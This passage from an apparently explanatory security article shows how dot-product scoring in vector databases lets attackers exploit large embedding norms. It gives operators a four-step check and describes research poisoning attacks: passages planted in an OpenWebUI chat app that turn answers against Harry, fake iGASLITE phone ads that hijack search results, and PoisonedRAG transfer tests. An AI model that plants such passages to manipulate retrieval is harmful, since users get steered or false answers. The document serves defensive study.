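The most common reason to rank by dot product is probably that the embedding model was trained for it. Qdrant's *Calendar Day 1*, a course page from July 2026, recommends the metric named in the model's documentation, or cosine similarity if none is named. This advice is good for search quality, but for a model like Contriever it leads the operator to dot product, the configuration that attackers exploit most easily.

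*Failure on document_parsing_exception*, a post on Elastic's forum, comes from a user who had embedded text with msmarco-distilbert-base-dot-prod-v3, a model trained for the dot product, and chose Elasticsearch's `dot_product` option to match. Elasticsearch rejected the data because the vectors didn't have unit length. The user could have switched to cosine similarity, losing some accuracy, or to `max_inner_product`, which preserves the model's intended ranking but also lets an attacker benefit from embeddings with large norms. Either change fixes the error, so someone who only wants the data to load may not realize that they differ in security.

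An operator can also change the scoring rule while trying to solve an unrelated problem. Qdrant's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as of June 2026, explains that stored vectors may differ from the ones a user uploaded because a cosine collection keeps only the normalized versions. It suggests the dot product to users who strictly need the originals, but that also makes the vectors' norms count in the ranking. An operator who needs both the original vectors and cosine ranking could store the originals elsewhere and keep the cosine collection for search.

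Replacing the embedding model is riskier because the search code can stay the same. pgvector's developers recommend the inner product for the best performance on vectors of length 1, such as OpenAI's. If a company follows this advice and later switches to Contriever to save money, it may re-embed its corpus and adjust the number of dimensions but leave its queries using the inner product. Before the switch, they ranked passages by cosine similarity alone, but now the norm also affects the ranking. Ordinary search results may look fine, or even improve, because Contriever was designed for the inner product.

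Checking the index settings isn't always enough to tell whether norms affect the score. In pgvector, the operator in the query determines the scoring rule, so an inner-product query ignores norms only if the stored vectors are normalized, even if the table also has a cosine index. Elastic's preview documentation of August 2026 describes a query type that can override a field's similarity function, including with `max_inner_product`. Norms would then affect the score if the query uses the original vectors. Elasticsearch keeps the original vectors of cosine fields available to scripts, so a custom scoring script could have the same effect.

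None of this shows how many live systems are exposed. Manuals list the available settings but not how many operators use each one, and a company can normalize embeddings in its own code before sending them to the database. Researchers could count the dot-product configurations in public code, but they would also have to identify the embedding model used with each one to tell whether norms matter.

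### Checking a system

An operator can find out whether norms affect the ranking in four steps.

1. **Measure the norms.** Embed a few hundred passages and queries with the same code that the live system uses, and calculate their norms before uploading them. A Qdrant cosine collection can't be used for this check, because every vector in it has norm 1. In pgvector, one query gives the range for the vectors already stored:

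```sql
SELECT min(vector_norm(embedding)), max(vector_norm(embedding))
FROM items;
```

2. **Find the scoring rule in use.** Look at the index settings, then at the queries themselves, including any scripts or overrides.

3. **Test with a lengthened vector.** In a test copy of the system, take the embedding of one passage as it comes out of the model. Store it once unchanged and once with every number multiplied by ten, sending both through any normalization step in the live code. Then run a query that the passage answers.

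4. **Repeat the check** whenever the embedding model, the database or the search code changes.

If both copies get the same score in the third step, the system ignores norms. If the lengthened copy scores about ten times as high, an attacker can benefit from a large norm. The ratio may not be exactly ten, because some software adds a constant to the score it displays or transforms it in another way, but the lengthened copy will still rank first. With Euclidean distance, the lengthened copy will usually rank far below the original, and software that enforces unit length will reject it.

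If all the stored embeddings have a norm of 1, apart from rounding, and the code normalizes every new passage in the same way, dot product and cosine similarity rank passages the same way. A narrow range of other norms does not guarantee this, because optimized text can reach norms far above those in a sample of ordinary writing, as the measurements on Contriever showed.

An operator who has decided on unit-norm vectors can enforce this in Postgres with a check constraint, which rejects rows that break a rule. A constraint requiring `vector_norm(embedding)` to be within 0.001 of 1 would have blocked the switch to Contriever described above and returned an error. If the model was trained for the dot product, the operator should first measure how much normalization reduces accuracy on their own queries, and consider clipping instead.

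### A poisoned chat application

A system that passes this check is still vulnerable to attacks that exploit embedding direction. Ben-Tov and Sharif successfully attacked cosine retrievers in both of their case studies.

The first is the attack on OpenWebUI, the chat application loaded with the seven Harry Potter novels. The researchers kept its default settings, including MiniLM as the embedding model, and used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. They reused ten passages that they had optimized with search queries about Harry Potter in their earlier MS MARCO experiment, inserting them at random positions in the first novel.

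OpenWebUI then split the books into chunks without regard to where the planted passages began or ended, so many chunks mixed planted text with the novel's own. This could have ruined the attack. The researchers asked 20 questions, written by GPT-4, about how the characters see Harry. GPT-4 also judged whether each answer was negative about him, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand.

The success rates given earlier are imprecise because they come from so few questions. Planted text reached the model for 65% of questions (95% confidence interval about 41% to 85%), and 35% of answers turned negative (about 15% to 59%). The difference from the unoptimized text is still much too large to be due to chance.

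The retrieval rate is surprisingly high for MiniLM. In the concept attacks on MS MARCO, ten passages reached the top 10 for only 37.9% of queries on this model, and here they had to reach the top three. The small corpus probably explains much of this, since seven novels make only several thousand chunks, while MS MARCO has millions of passages. The novels also consist of scenes and dialogue, which rarely answer a question about Harry's reputation directly, so the planted text had weak competition. A company's internal documents might be a similarly small collection, but a question that they answer clearly would be harder to hijack.

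### An invented phone brand

The second case study used the E5 retriever, and its ten planted advertisements for the invented phone iGASLITE faced much stronger competition. Ben-Tov and Sharif used a language model to write about 150 questions that a phone buyer might ask, such as which phone has the best battery. They added 200 passages promoting real brands to MS MARCO, including direct answers to such questions and real advertising copy.

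As in their other concept attacks, the researchers kept half of the questions for the test. For the real brands, they counted a question as a success if any of the top 10 results contained one of the brand's keywords.

| Brand | Passages containing its keywords | In the top 10 before the attack | In the top 10 after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iPhone | 114,900 | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| Galaxy | 13,700 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
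| Pixel | 37,400 | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| OnePlus | 77 | 16.2% | 15.0% |
| Xiaomi | 212 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| iGASLITE | 10 | 0.0% | 76.2% |

These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 80, so the test set probably had 80 questions, slightly more than half of 150. If so, iGASLITE appeared for 61 questions, and after the attack the iPhone appeared for two fewer, the Pixel for three fewer and OnePlus for one fewer. The planted advertisements mostly displaced other passages about the same brands or about no brand, so a rival company would have had trouble noticing the attack from its own visibility.

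Comparing the ten planted passages with 114,900 makes the attack look more efficient than it was. The iPhone's keywords include "Apple", which also matches passages about fruit, and the Pixel's keywords probably match passages about images. Few of these passages would rank high for a question about which phone to buy. The 200 added passages are a better comparison, and ten is 5% of that number.

The advertisement absurdly claims that the phone deletes the user's most important photos and sets alarms for 3 a.m. A person would not buy the phone after reading this, but the retriever ranks text by similarity to the question, regardless of whether the phone is good. In a RAG system, the language model might notice the problem and warn the user, but the experiment measured only what the search returned.

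### What is known about real attacks

Attackers may not need to optimize their text for the system they target. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted passages from the PoisonedRAG attack in the full Natural Questions corpus. Their system used Faiss and the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2, while the original attack had targeted Contriever. Without a defense, the system gave the attacker's answer to 79% of 100 target questions. When they removed the copied question from the start of each passage and added a plausible title, the attack still succeeded 56% of the time. Nobody had searched for text with a large embedding norm on this model, so the passages' relevance is a much more likely explanation for the attack's success than their embedding norms.

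Researchers ran all of these tests on their own copies of the software. The tests show that common components are vulnerable, but not whether anyone has poisoned a live system by exploiting norms. An attacker with a narrow target has little reason to rely on norms, and a passage that appeared for many unrelated questions because of its large norm would be easier to notice.

To prove that a real attack relied on norms, an investigator would need the planted text, the exact embedding model and the scoring rule that the system used at the time. They could then normalize every passage embedding and rank the passages again for the affected queries. If the planted passage dropped out of the top k, its norm had been necessary for the attack, and if it stayed, its direction alone was enough. Operators who log only the text of retrieved passages, without the model version and scoring rule, could not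 run this test after an upgrade.
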